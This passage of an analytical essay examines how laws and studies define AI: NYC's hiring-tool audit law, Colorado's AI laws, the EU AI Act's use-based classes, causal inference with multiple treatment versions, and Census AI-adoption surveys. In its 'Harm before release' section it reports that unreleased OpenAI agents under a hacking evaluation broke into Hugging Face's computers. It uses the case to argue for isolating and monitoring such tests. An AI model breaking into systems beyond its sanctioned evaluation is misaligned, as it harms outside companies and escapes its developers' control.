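New York City tried a narrower rule before the European duties were due to start. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to "automated employment decision tools". An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities:

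impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so its effect depends on whether applicants, journalists and lawyers can read the figures.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and candidate notices the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use automated hiring tools and others may have concluded that the law does not cover theirs. The title refers to the resulting problem that outsiders cannot tell whether these employers are complying.

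The definition gives employers a good deal of room to judge themselves exempt. A tool counts only if it substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion, and the city's rules recognise three ways of doing so:

- the employer relies on the tool's output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

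The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight, even if the score removes half of the applicants in practice. Recruiters rarely write down such weights, and an employer that decides it is exempt does not have to tell anyone. Under the European draft guidelines, by contrast, a tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if recruiters may override the ranking.

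A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that exemptions do not explain all of the silence. The city department that enforces the law had found one apparent violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

The city's law also depends on technique, since its rules cover only methods in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. An employer that scores applicants by a formula whose weights a manager picked needs no audit, although that formula may reject the same people as one whose weights a computer picked.

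### Colorado's law before it applied

Colorado adopted a much broader law in May 2024. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as employment, lending, housing, education or health care. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact caused by using the system.

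That version never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies mainly on telling people that a system is in use, explaining adverse decisions and letting people ask for human review. As of early December 2026, Colorado employers and lenders have no duties under either version.

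The replacement also changed the law's subject from "artificial intelligence systems" to "automated decision-making technology". New York's task force had worked with a similar term in 2018 and could not agree on what it covered. Colorado's term is easier to apply because the law ties it to a list of decisions, so the law covers an ordinary spreadsheet only if it influences one of them.

### The case for regulating use

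The main argument for defining AI by use is that the harm a system does depends on how people use it. The same language model can suggest names for a cat or rank job applicants, but only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. A definition by technique, compute or capability puts both uses in the same class, so a rule based on it must regulate either the first too heavily or the second too lightly.

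A use-based rule also need not depend on how the software works. It can stay the same when developers replace decision trees with neural networks, and a lender cannot avoid it by switching. Regulators can often identify the use from a contract or by asking an employer, without measuring computing operations or running tests. A use-based rule also puts the duty on companies that know the setting. The developer of a general model cannot know which jobs an employer will advertise, but the firm selling the hiring product can at least test it on realistic applications.

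Most of these advantages depend on the rule ignoring the technique. The AI Act ignores it only once a system counts as AI, and the housing office's points formula probably does not qualify. The formula can deny a family a home for the same bad reason as a neural network, and perhaps more often, since a small office is unlikely to test it.

### Whether the rule needs the word "AI"

European law already defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, whether or not the software learns or infers. The formula probably qualifies, because it automatically processes applicants' income and circumstances to rank their need. The AI Act uses this concept in several places, including the exemption for minor tasks and the list of law enforcement uses, but only for systems that already count as AI. Legislators could instead have used it to define which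 systems the rules on decisions about people cover.

People who want to keep the word "AI" can reply that learned systems bring particular dangers. The recitals to the European Union's amendments mention bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency. A points formula that fits on one page is predictable and transparent, and it has no training data, so a duty to check that data would be pointless.

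That is a reason to vary the duties, though, as the Act already does. Its data quality requirements apply in full to high-risk systems that learn from data, but cover only the testing data of those that do not. Legislators could extend this approach by requiring anyone who automates decisions about benefits, jobs or credit to test for unfair results and explain refusals, and by adding further duties for systems that learned their rules from data. The definition of AI would then determine how much a company has to do, but applicants would have basic protection whether or not logistic regression counts as AI.

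Dropping the term "artificial intelligence" from a law would extend it to many small employers and offices with simple spreadsheets. The list of uses limits this, since a spreadsheet that tracks office supplies isn't used to make decisions about people. Lawmakers who still found the burden too great could exempt small organisations or minor decisions. Those exemptions would at least be related to the amount of harm, unlike an exemption for formulas whose weights a person chose.

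Product safety law needs the term "artificial intelligence" even less. A faulty gas valve can poison a family whether software or a spring controls it, and the law on gas appliances covered both kinds of valve before the AI Act.

### Models without a single use

The main objection to definitions by use is that a general-purpose model has no particular use until somebody gives it one. Europe therefore has separate duties for general-purpose models, and most of these duties apply regardless of use. For systems built on these models, such as chatbots, the European Commission looks at how the provider presents the product. A chatbot counts as high-risk if the provider's materials present it as suitable for nearly everything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertisements show a manager using the chatbot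 to sort CVs.

A provider that clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses can keep its system out of the high-risk class. If an employer sets up the provider's chatbot to rank applicants, the employer has changed its purpose and takes on the provider's duties. Under the amended Act, the provider does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This is logical because the employer chose the use, but it leaves a small employer responsible for testing a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

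Misuse is harder to cover with a definition based on use. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and classifies systems only by their purpose. Companies do not sell chatbots for writing malware, and criminals do not register their uses, so the classification does not account for this kind of misuse.

European legislators departed from this approach when they banned systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the new rule if its system's purpose is to produce such images, or if the system's design or capabilities make them a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent them. The second condition is closer to a definition by capability. Legislators seem to have added it because a ban limited to declared purposes would not have covered general image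 generators.

### Harm before release

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a difficult case for any rule based on use. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that broke in and had not released them, so they had no customers or sales material to indicate an intended purpose.

The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is doubtful that an evaluation counts as such testing when it reaches another company's computers, because the Act's rules on such testing are meant for planned trials. Even if it did count, the agents would not be high-risk, because taking part in a hacking evaluation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

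The high-risk class is meant to make companies take precautions before harm occurs, but it would have required none here. Defenders of use-based rules can fairly answer that no single rule has to prevent everything and that breaking into computers is already illegal, but existing law mostly applies after the damage is done.

A rule could instead regulate the evaluation itself, much as governments regulate laboratories that handle dangerous viruses even if nobody sells the viruses. It might require a company that tests models for hacking ability to isolate them and monitor them closely. Such a rule would still be based on what people do with a system, but it would also need a criterion for which models it covers, since a university course that lets students try a weak model on a practice network does not need the same precautions. That criterion would have to be based on capability, or on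 compute as a proxy for it.

### What the rules catch

The table applies the European class and New York's law to the seven test cases and compares them with a hypothetical rule for any automated decision about a person's job, credit or benefits.

| Test case | High-risk under the AI Act | Local Law 144 | Any automated decision about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing formula | probably not, because it is not AI | no | yes |
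| Credit score | yes, if logistic regression counts as AI | no | yes |
| Chess program | no | no | no |
| Protein-design model | no | no | no |
| Frontier language model | not by itself; a chatbot built on it may be | only if an employer scores applicants with it | only when someone uses it that way |
| Small model trained on its outputs | the same | the same | the same |
| Hiring product | yes | only if its ranking carries enough weight | yes |

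Definition by use succeeds most clearly with the hiring product. Tests of compute and capability could only classify the model inside it, while the European rule applies to the firm that built the product and, through separate duties, to the employer that uses it. The exemption for minor tasks does not apply to the credit score, because scoring a borrower is profiling, so whether the European rule covers the score depends on whether it counts as AI. The hypothetical rule covers the three systems that make decisions about people, whether or not they count as AI.

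The frontier model and the small model trained on its outputs have identical entries. This is right for a rule about fairness, since an applicant rejected by the weaker model is no better off. But it is a serious fault in a rule about weapons or hacking, because the models may differ greatly in what they can help someone do. The protein-design model is outside all three rules, and adding "designing toxins" to the list of uses would not change that, since its developer intends it for medicines.

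## What a causal claim requires of a definition

A legislature can put the housing formula, the credit score and the hiring product under one rule, but a researcher studying how such systems affect applicants has less freedom to group them. The result of a study is usually one number, such as a change in the share of women who reach an interview, and three systems that work differently may well change that share by different amounts. Statisticians have worked out fairly exactly when one number can describe the effects of several different things, and their conditions are also a good test of a definition of AI.

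### The same person with and without a treatment

In statistics a treatment is anything whose effect a study estimates, such as a drug, a training course or a piece of software. Its effect on a person is the difference between Y(1), the person's outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), their outcome over the same period without it.

effect on one person = Y(1) − Y(0)

Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because only one of them can happen. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) uses Greek gods as example patients. Zeus dies after a heart transplant but would have lived without it. The transplant killed him, but no doctor can see this, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

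Average effects are easier to learn about than individual ones. Hernán and Robins list both potential outcomes for twenty members of Zeus's family. Ten would die if everybody had the operation and ten if nobody did, so the average effect is zero, although the operation would kill six of them and save six others. Researchers in a real study observe only one outcome per person, but they can still estimate the average. If they assign the operation by coin toss, the two groups will tend to be alike in everything else, and the difference between their death rates estimates the average effect.

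A study also has to connect these hypothetical outcomes to the ones it records. Statisticians do this by assuming consistency, which means that a person who got the treatment shows the outcome Y(1). The assumption holds only if the treatment, such as "a heart transplant", means one thing. Suppose Zeus would survive an operation by Asclepios but die after one by Hygieia. Y(1) then has two values, so the effect of a heart transplant on Zeus is not well defined.

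In 1980 the statistician Donald Rubin named the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires that one person's outcome not depend on the treatments other people get, and that no treatment have hidden versions that lead to different outcomes. AI can easily violate the first requirement, since a chatbot that improves one applicant's letter makes the other letters look worse. But the second is the one that depends on how a researcher defines AI.

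Versions do no harm if they make no difference. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, call this condition treatment variation irrelevance:

Y(1, version A) = Y(1, version B) for every person.

They add that the condition can hold for one outcome and fail for another. Two chatbots might save a clerk the same amount of time on a letter while one produces made-up facts far more often. A study could then treat the chatbots as one treatment when measuring time, but not when measuring errors. In practice, researchers accept slightly less than exact equality. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a review of methods for anthropologists, the variation only has to be too small to change the effect meaningfully.

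### How vague is too vague

Hernán and Robins imagine that Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he dies of a heart attack at 49. If he gains it by eating more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50. "The effect of gaining 20 kilograms" is therefore too vague to have a value. Changing a person's weight requires changing something else, such as exercise or diet, which may affect the heart independently of weight.

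"Adopting AI" is vague in the same way. A firm that adopts AI buys a particular product, may train its staff, and may dismiss some of them, and each of these steps can change the firm's output by itself.

Hernán made the argument in an essay titled "Does Water Kill?" John Snow had concluded that water was killing people in London's cholera epidemic of 1854, but most water is harmless. In *Versions of Treatment*, slides for a Princeton seminar, Lundberg (2019) makes the question more precise one detail at a time. The resulting question is whether a swig of fresh water from the Broad Street pump, between 31 August and 10 September, with no rehydration treatment once diarrhoea starts, kills people who would have lived if they had drunk only from other pumps.

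The question of whether AI makes programmers faster also needs to be more specific. It might become whether programmers at a bank close more bug reports in a week with an hour of training and access to one named coding assistant, in the version on sale in spring 2026, than with the editor they already had.

Hernán and Robins accept that complete precision is neither necessary nor possible. A definition is good enough when experts agree that the remaining differences do not affect the outcome, though the experts may later turn out to be wrong. In one of Hernán and Robins's examples, a study of exercise can leave out the direction in which someone runs around a park.

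An AI product's name is rarely detailed enough to define a treatment. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), a paper about AI programs that analyse research data, counts any change to the model, the instructions, the tools or a threshold as a new version. This includes an update by the company that hosts the model, even if the name stays the same. If one person used a chatbot in March and another used it in June, they may have had different treatments without knowing it. A fixed configuration may answer the same question differently on two occasions, but it is still the same version because the probability of each answer has not changed.

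Some epidemiologists think Hernán asks for too much. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that on this view obesity could not count as a cause of death, since people become obese in many ways, and that epidemiologists would then study only interventions rather than the causes of disease. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defends such causes in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*. He counts a variable as a cause if other things respond to changes in it, even if nobody can manipulate it. Lundberg explains that in practice a researcher draws a diagram of which variables affect which, with exercise and smoking as separate variables that influence both weight and death, and adds a variable if something is still vague.

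Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt reply in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* that an intervention should ideally be sufficiently specific but need not be feasible. The dispute matters less for AI than for obesity. People put on weight without deciding to, but somebody chose and switched on almost every AI system in use, so a researcher can usually find out which system it was. A researcher who prefers Pearl's diagrams would also have to identify the system, because the choice of product would be one of the variables.

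### Two tools and two correct answers

Suppose that a school system, or any other large employer, uses two AI tools. Tool A raises a person's score on some test of performance by 10 points, and tool B lowers it by 5. If a fraction p of the users have tool A and the rest have tool B, the average effect of "using AI" is

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5.

In one study, 80% of users have tool A, and the estimated effect is +7. In another, 30% have it, and the estimated effect is −0.5. Both studies are properly randomised and have large samples, and each estimate is correct for its own mix of tools. If a third of users had tool A, the average effect would be zero, even though both tools have an effect.

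A reviewer who sees only the two averages will probably conclude that the evidence on AI is mixed, or that AI suits the people in one study better than those in the other. Lundberg warns that the effects of different treatments can be mistaken for different effects of one treatment on different people. A manager who reads about the 7-point gain could make a more expensive mistake by buying tool B.

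The damage is easy to repair if both studies report their shares. Write a for the effect of tool A and b for that of tool B. The reviewer then has two equations,

0.8a + 0.2b = 7

0.3a + 0.7b = −0.5,

and their only solution is a = 10 and b = −5. This works only if each tool has the same effect in both groups of users. Without the shares the averages are compatible with endless pairs of effects, including two tools worth 7 points each in the first study.

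Sometimes the shares are not enough either. Hernán and Robins describe two trials of an operation with the same kinds of patients and the same protocol, which does not specify who should operate on whom. In the first trial, experienced surgeons take the high-risk patients, and almost everyone survives. In the second, patients go to surgeons without regard to risk or experience, and many of the high-risk patients die.

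The same can happen with software. Suppose half of an office's tasks are hard and half are easy. A strong tool adds 10 points on a hard task and a weak one adds nothing, while either tool adds 2 points on an easy task. If the staff use the strong tool for all the hard tasks and the weak one for all the easy tasks, the average gain is 6 points. If they pick a tool at random for each task, the average gain is 3.5 points. The tools are the same in both cases, and each handles half of the tasks.

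### When more AI looks worse than less

Many studies measure totals, such as years of schooling or hours of exercise, that combine different kinds of schooling or exercise. Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, found that such totals can mislead even when researchers assign the treatments at random. Their example is the time children spend on homework, music and sport. The problem is easier to see in a study that counts how many AI tools each employee has.

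Suppose three tools add 10, 3 and 4 points, and their effects add up. For each employee, a company can afford either the 10-point tool or the two cheaper ones, and it chooses between them at random. Employees with one tool gain 10 points and employees with two gain 7. A researcher who recorded only the number of tools would report that a second tool reduces the gain by 3 points, although every tool helps everyone who uses it.

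The lottery was fair, so the two groups of employees are alike. But the employees with two tools did not get a second tool on top of the first. They got two weaker tools in place of the strong one. Caetano and colleagues call such a comparison incongruent, which means that the total goes up while at least one component goes down. They show how to rewrite it as a sum of ordinary gains from adding one tool:

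−3 = 4 + 3 − 10.

The 4 is the gain from adding the 4-point tool to the 3-point tool, the 3 is the gain from adding the 3-point tool to the 10-point tool, and the 10 is the gain from adding the 10-point tool to the 3-point tool. All three gains are positive, but the last enters with a minus sign, which statisticians call a negative weight. A larger gain from the 10-point tool therefore lowers the apparent effect of "a second tool".

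How bad this gets depends on the lottery. The table gives the results for three lotteries with the same tools.

| Who gets which tools | Average gain with one tool | Average gain with two tools | Apparent effect of a second tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single tool and every pair equally likely | 5.7 | 11.3 | +5.7 |
| 80% of one-tool staff have the best tool; 80% of two-tool staff have the two weaker ones; the other choices 10% each | 8.7 | 8.3 | −0.4 |
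| The best tool alone or the two weaker ones together | 10 | 7 | −3 |

In the first row, the result is the average of the three tools' effects, as most readers would expect, but even this result has more than one interpretation. It is the average of the six possible gains from adding one tool to another, which range from 3 to 10. It is also the average change in score from three swaps, each replacing one tool with the other two (−3, 11 and 9). Both averages are 5.7, and the data give no reason to prefer either description. This is what Caetano and colleagues mean when they say that the weights are not unique.

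In the second row, every description involves swaps, because four-fifths of the one-tool employees have the best tool but only a fifth of the two-tool employees do. At least 60% of the comparison therefore has to be between people who lost the best tool and people who had it.

The share of incongruent comparisons grows with the number of tools. With three tools, 3 of the 15 possible comparisons between neighbouring totals are incongruent, and with five tools 130 of 210 are. Caetano and colleagues also found incongruence in American time diaries of children from poorer families when they added up hours of lessons, sport, volunteering and after-school programmes. At several totals, between 30% and 40% of the comparison was unavoidably incongruent, and at the highest total all of it was. When they left such comparisons out, the estimated link between these activities and children's social and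 emotional skills was about twice as large. These were simple comparisons of averages rather than a trial, so they illustrate how much the adding up can matter but don't show what sport does for a child.

Negative weights do not always occur, as the first row of the table shows. They disappear when the researcher compares people who have a given amount of the treatment with people who have none. In the third lottery, employees with one tool do 10 points better than colleagues with no tools, and those with two do 7 points better. Both figures are correct averages, weighted by the share of each combination.

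A very broad definition of AI rules out this solution. If a spreadsheet formula counts as AI, almost every office has some. A researcher using this definition can only compare offices that have more AI with offices that have less, which is the kind of comparison that can go wrong.

If a lottery assigned the tools and the study recorded which ones each person got, researchers can check whether their total is too coarse by comparing people with the same number of tools. Here the employees with a single tool would gain 10, 3 or 4 points depending on the tool, so "one tool" is not one treatment. The check is impossible if the study recorded only the number of tools.

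### When a broad class is safe

A causal claim can cover every member of a class only if they all have the same effect on the outcome in question. Applying this test to definitions of AI is new, but philosophers of science use a similar one. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* counts a variable as suitable for studying an outcome only if interventions on it are well defined with respect to that outcome. Methods for estimating effects rely on the same idea. The method in *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026) lets an analyst merge versions of a treatment only if each person would have the same outcome under all of them.

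Sartori's cat-dog passes the causal test for having four legs but fails it for barking. Sartori's rule concerns attributes, while the causal test concerns effects, so a concept can pass one and fail the other. "Contains a neural network" is a precise attribute that nobody has stretched, yet a postcode reader and a frontier model are unlikely to save an office the same number of hours. A class with an unclear boundary can still suit a particular question. A study of whether people appeal more often when a refusal comes with reasons could include both the housing formula and a neural network, provided the reasons read the same.

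For some questions, even the word "AI" defines a treatment well enough. Hernán and Robins mention a study in which employers look at photographs of applicants and decide whether to offer them an interview. How an applicant became obese may not matter there, because the employer responds only to the photograph. Similarly, a researcher could tell half of a group of rejected applicants that "artificial intelligence" assessed them and the other half that a person did. The treatment is the sentence about artificial intelligence, which is the same for everyone who receives it, whatever they think it means.

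### Technique, compute, capability and use

For each way of defining AI, the table lists one outcome that members of the class probably affect in similar ways and one that they probably affect differently.

| Basis of the definition | Example of a class | Probably alike | Probably not alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | systems with large neural networks | whether staff can trace a decision by hand | hours saved at work |
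| Training compute | models above 10²⁵ FLOP | demand for specialised chips during training | speed of office work |
| Capability | models that pass a fixed programming test | whether a programmer can hand over a task like those in the test | quality of medical advice |
| Use | software that ranks job applicants | recruiters' reading time, if they read only the top twenty | who gets an interview |

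Defining AI by technique works best when the outcome follows from the technique itself, as opacity does. In most questions about work, health or education, the outcome does not follow from the technique itself.

A compute threshold divides a continuous quantity into two categories, and VanderWeele and Hernán worked out what a study estimates after such a division. In their example, they measured loneliness among 229 older people in Chicago on a scale from 20 to 80 and counted everyone above 35 as lonely. The lonely group later scored 2.44 points higher on average than the others on a depression scale that runs to 60. If the researchers had accounted for all confounders, this difference would estimate the result of an experiment that gave each person in one group a loneliness level drawn at random from the scores above 35, and each person in the other group a level drawn at random from the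 scores at or below 35. Nobody could run such an experiment, and if nobody knows what caused the loneliness, it is hard to tell whether the researchers accounted for all confounders.

In a study, "using a model above 10²⁵ FLOP" likewise means using a model drawn at random from those above the threshold, with each model's probability proportional to the number of people in the sample who used it. If most users move to a newer model, the effect of using a model above the threshold changes even though the threshold doesn't.

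Capability is closer to what produces the effects of AI at work, at least when the test resembles the job. But a capability test measures the best result anyone can get from a model, while a study measures the results ordinary users get, so a class defined by capability leaves out part of the treatment.

The most natural way to start a causal question is with how the software is used. Once a researcher decides to study the ranking of job applicants, the relevant outcomes are fairly clear, and so is the alternative, usually a recruiter who reads every application. But a definition by use doesn't identify the software, and a spreadsheet and a frontier model can rank the same applicants in opposite orders. The researcher still has to specify the product and its version.

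### The case for an average

A strong objection is that every treatment has versions, and if that ruled out causal claims, few would survive in medicine or social science. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of breastfeeding, which some mothers stop within weeks and others continue for months, with or without bottles. Caetano and colleagues point out that a year of schooling can mean almost anything, yet economists have studied its effects for decades.

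VanderWeele and Hernán defend the average on practical grounds. A patient choosing between surgery and radiation often cannot choose the surgeon, and a health service cannot send every patient to its best surgeon, so the average result of surgery is the relevant one. The same reasoning applies to an employer that offers staff a choice of AI tools. If the employer wants to know whether the offer is worth its price, the right answer is the average over the tools that staff actually pick, which here is +7.

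Many people will ignore such an offer, so its average effect on all staff will differ from the tools' average effect on users. Suppose half of the staff use the tools, and four-fifths of those users choose tool A from the earlier example. The average effect of the tools on users is 7 points, and the average effect of the offer on all staff is 3.5 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the two separately. The effect of the offer is useful for decisions about large-scale AI rollouts, where uptake will vary, and the effect on users shows what the tools do for them.

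Averaging can work even for a chatbot that never gives the same answer twice. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) define each answer as a separate treatment, then average over users and the answers the program actually produces. If a company wants to know whether friendlier answers keep people talking longer, this method gives the effect of friendly answers as the program writes them, including whatever else tends to accompany friendliness. This combined effect is more useful than the effect of friendliness alone to a company considering steering its program towards friendlier answers.

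Researchers still have to choose what to average over. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) discusses experiments in which the treatment is a text or a picture. To estimate the effect of swearing in social media posts, a researcher can average over all posts or only over the kinds of post in which people swear, and the answers may differ. Writing a few posts that are identical except for the swearing isolates its effect, but those posts may be unlike anything people really post. A random sample of real posts is realistic, but the posts with swearing may also be about different topics. A trial of AI tools involves a similar choice between one tightly controlled version and a sample of the tools on the market.

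The defence therefore holds only for the mix of versions in the study. VanderWeele and Hernán note that "treatment is better than control" is always relative to how people currently come to have one version or another. The comparison condition also has versions. A study may find that AI beats "no AI" on average even if a well-designed checklist, which few offices in the comparison group used, would have beaten every AI tool.

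Outside a randomised trial, the researcher also has to account for anything that influences both whether people get the treatment and which version they get, even if it has no other influence on the outcome. VanderWeele and Hernán give the example of a patient's health plan, which may affect both the chance of surgery and the choice of surgeon. Similarly, a contract with a software supplier could affect both whether people use AI and which system they use.

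Suppose half of all firms have a contract with the supplier of tool A. Of these firms, 80% adopt AI, always tool A. Of the other firms, only 20% adopt AI, always tool B. The contract makes no other difference. Four-fifths of the adopters then have tool A, and adopters do 7 points better on average than firms without AI, which is the correct effect for the adopters. But if every firm adopted AI, half would have tool A and half tool B, and the average gain would be 2.5 points. Among the firms that have not yet adopted AI, four-fifths would get tool B, and the average effect would be a loss of 2 points. A government that read about the 7-point gain and paid the remaining firms to adopt AI would make them worse off.

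### What a study has to report

An average over a mix of tools is a valid answer only if readers know the mix. According to the *Principles and Guidelines*, a complete description of what a trial estimates names the population, the treatment, the comparator, the outcome and any variables on which the estimate depends. For a treatment as varied as AI, the arguments above add some detail to that list. A study should report:

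- the products, the model versions and the dates of use, including any update during the study;
- the share of participants who used each product, and the share who used none;
- who decided which person got which product, and for which tasks;
- what the comparison group used instead, down to the spreadsheets;
- the result for each product, where the numbers allow it, and in any case a comparison with people who had none of them.

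The result for each product is the hardest to supply, because splitting a sample of 400 people among six tools leaves too few per tool for a precise estimate. A study that cannot supply it should still report the shares, since other researchers can combine several such studies, as in the two equations above. Readers can also use the result for each product to work out the effect for a different mix. A firm whose staff would split evenly between tools A and B should expect 2.5 points rather than 7, if its staff resemble those in the study and match tools to tasks similarly.

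The dates matter because a treatment can disappear. Hernán and Robins describe a researcher who defines a heart transplant as an operation by a surgeon with at least ten recent transplants, then finds that every surgeon in the data has done between five and nine. The definition is precise, but nobody in the data had the treatment. The researcher can use the data only by assuming that surgeons learn nothing relevant after the fifth operation. Similarly, someone who uses a 2024 study to decide whether to buy an AI tool in December 2026 has to assume that the newer model would change the outcome no more than the old one did. This kind of assumption may be roughly right for surgeons with five operations instead of ten, but it is hard to believe for language models two years apart. Readers can question the assumption about language models only if the study names the model.

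## Surveys and trials that treat AI as one thing

Much of what governments know about the spread of AI comes from surveys that don't ask which product a firm uses. The US Census Bureau, for example, surveys about 1.2 million businesses in groups of 200,000 and receives around 20,000 answers in each two-week round. Respondents can say that their business uses AI, that it doesn't, or that they don't know, and about one in ten say they don't know. The result depends heavily on what the question counts as using AI.

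### The Census Bureau's new question

From September 2023 until October 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". Measured adoption had risen slowly to about 10% of firms under the old wording and jumped to 17% under the new one. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording, since firms could now count AI used in marketing, administration or finance.

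The U.S. Census Bureau had chosen the old wording to measure AI in a firm's actual production and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Bureau presents the new wording as part of adapting the survey to new tools. It made the change when it began a longer set of questions about 15 business functions, from human resources to research.

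Sartori would probably have approved of the change, because the Bureau openly dropped an attribute and got a more general concept that covers more firms. The old question was a reasonable measure of AI use in production, but it was too narrow for measuring how many firms used AI at all, although researchers used it for that purpose.

The change also affected comparisons between industries. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that the measured rate rose by 10.6 percentage points, or 47%, in professional services such as law and consulting, and by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing. These figures imply that professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to use AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one. A plausible reason is that the old question covered only AI used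 to produce goods or services, which includes a lawyer drafting a contract with a chatbot but not a factory writing its advertisements with one.

A graph that joins the two series would show the share of firms using AI nearly doubling between October 2025 and May 2026, from 10% to just under 20%. Under the new wording alone, the share rose only from about 17% to just under 20%.

### American and European firms

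The main European survey covers 32 countries and asks firms whether they use any of eight technologies for any business purpose. The technologies include machine learning, speech recognition and software that generates language. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production and 35% in marketing and sales.

The St. Louis Fed economists used these answers to estimate how much AI use the old American question had left out. About 7% of American firms used AI in production in early 2025, compared with about 4% in the EU. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. From this relationship, the economists estimated that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose, roughly the same as in the Netherlands, one of the heaviest users in Europe.

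Several early papers took the low American figure as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. They then had to explain why 35% to 40% of workers said they used AI at work when only 5% to 7% of firms did. The St. Louis Fed economists conclude that this puzzle was mostly not real. The survey had measured AI in production, but the papers treated the result as a measure of AI in general, which is concept stretching.

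The new Census question later suggested that the 34% estimate was too high. By October 2025, 10% of firms used AI in production. The European relationship predicts that about 45% would then use AI for some purpose, but the new question found 17%. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but the economists found that leaving them out of the American data makes little difference. They suspect that a list of eight technologies reminds people of uses that a general question does not. Census supplements that asked about more technologies or more business functions did find higher rates, which supports this explanation. But the relationship between production and other uses may be different in the United States, so only part of the gap has been shown to come from the old wording.

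### 18%, 41% or 78%

Allen compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. The table adds a figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper based on the Bureau's longer questionnaire.

| Survey | Who answers | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | someone at the firm | share of firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | the same | share of workers whose firm does so | 32% |
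| Real-Time Population Survey | individuals | share of the labour force that uses generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | senior executives | share of workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | senior executives | share of workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |

Counting workers instead of firms can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 910, and only the tenth uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers are at a firm that does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

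Allen thinks such differences in what the surveys sample and count are the main reason for the gap between 18% and 78%. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only from 18% to 32%, about 14 of the 60 percentage points, which suggests these differences are not the main reason. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the wording of the questions and from who answers them. Allen mentions that executives may now feel pressure to report that their firms use AI, and that people who answer the Census survey may still think it covers only substantial use.

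Neither version of the Census question defines AI. Both rely on a few examples. The old version listed machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition, followed by "etc." A lender that uses the credit score in the second test case might count it as machine learning if the person answering knows how the lender's statisticians calculated the weights. A firm that buys the hiring product may not know it contains a language model.

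A more exact definition might not help. The Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) warns that ordinary respondents may not understand a technical definition, and that some people use AI without knowing it because it is part of other software. An engineer could easily apply a definition based on technique, but a shopkeeper probably cannot tell whether the shop's booking software learns from data. Surveys could instead ask about tasks, such as drafting text or ranking job applicants, which the shopkeeper can at least see.

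### Whether AI costs jobs

The choice of measure can also change what researchers conclude about AI and employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* measures a firm's use of AI in several ways. One is breadth, the number of business functions, such as marketing or finance, in which the firm uses AI. Another is whether its workers use AI in their own tasks, such as writing or searching for information. Workers do this at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms use AI in a business function, and some firms have only one of the two kinds of use.

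Firms that use AI in more functions, or that invest more in adapting their operations to it, are more likely to report that AI has reduced employment. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks has no significant link with reported job cuts once the analysis accounts for the other two measures. Conclusions about whether AI is linked to job cuts could therefore depend on whether researchers measure AI by workers' tasks or by business functions.

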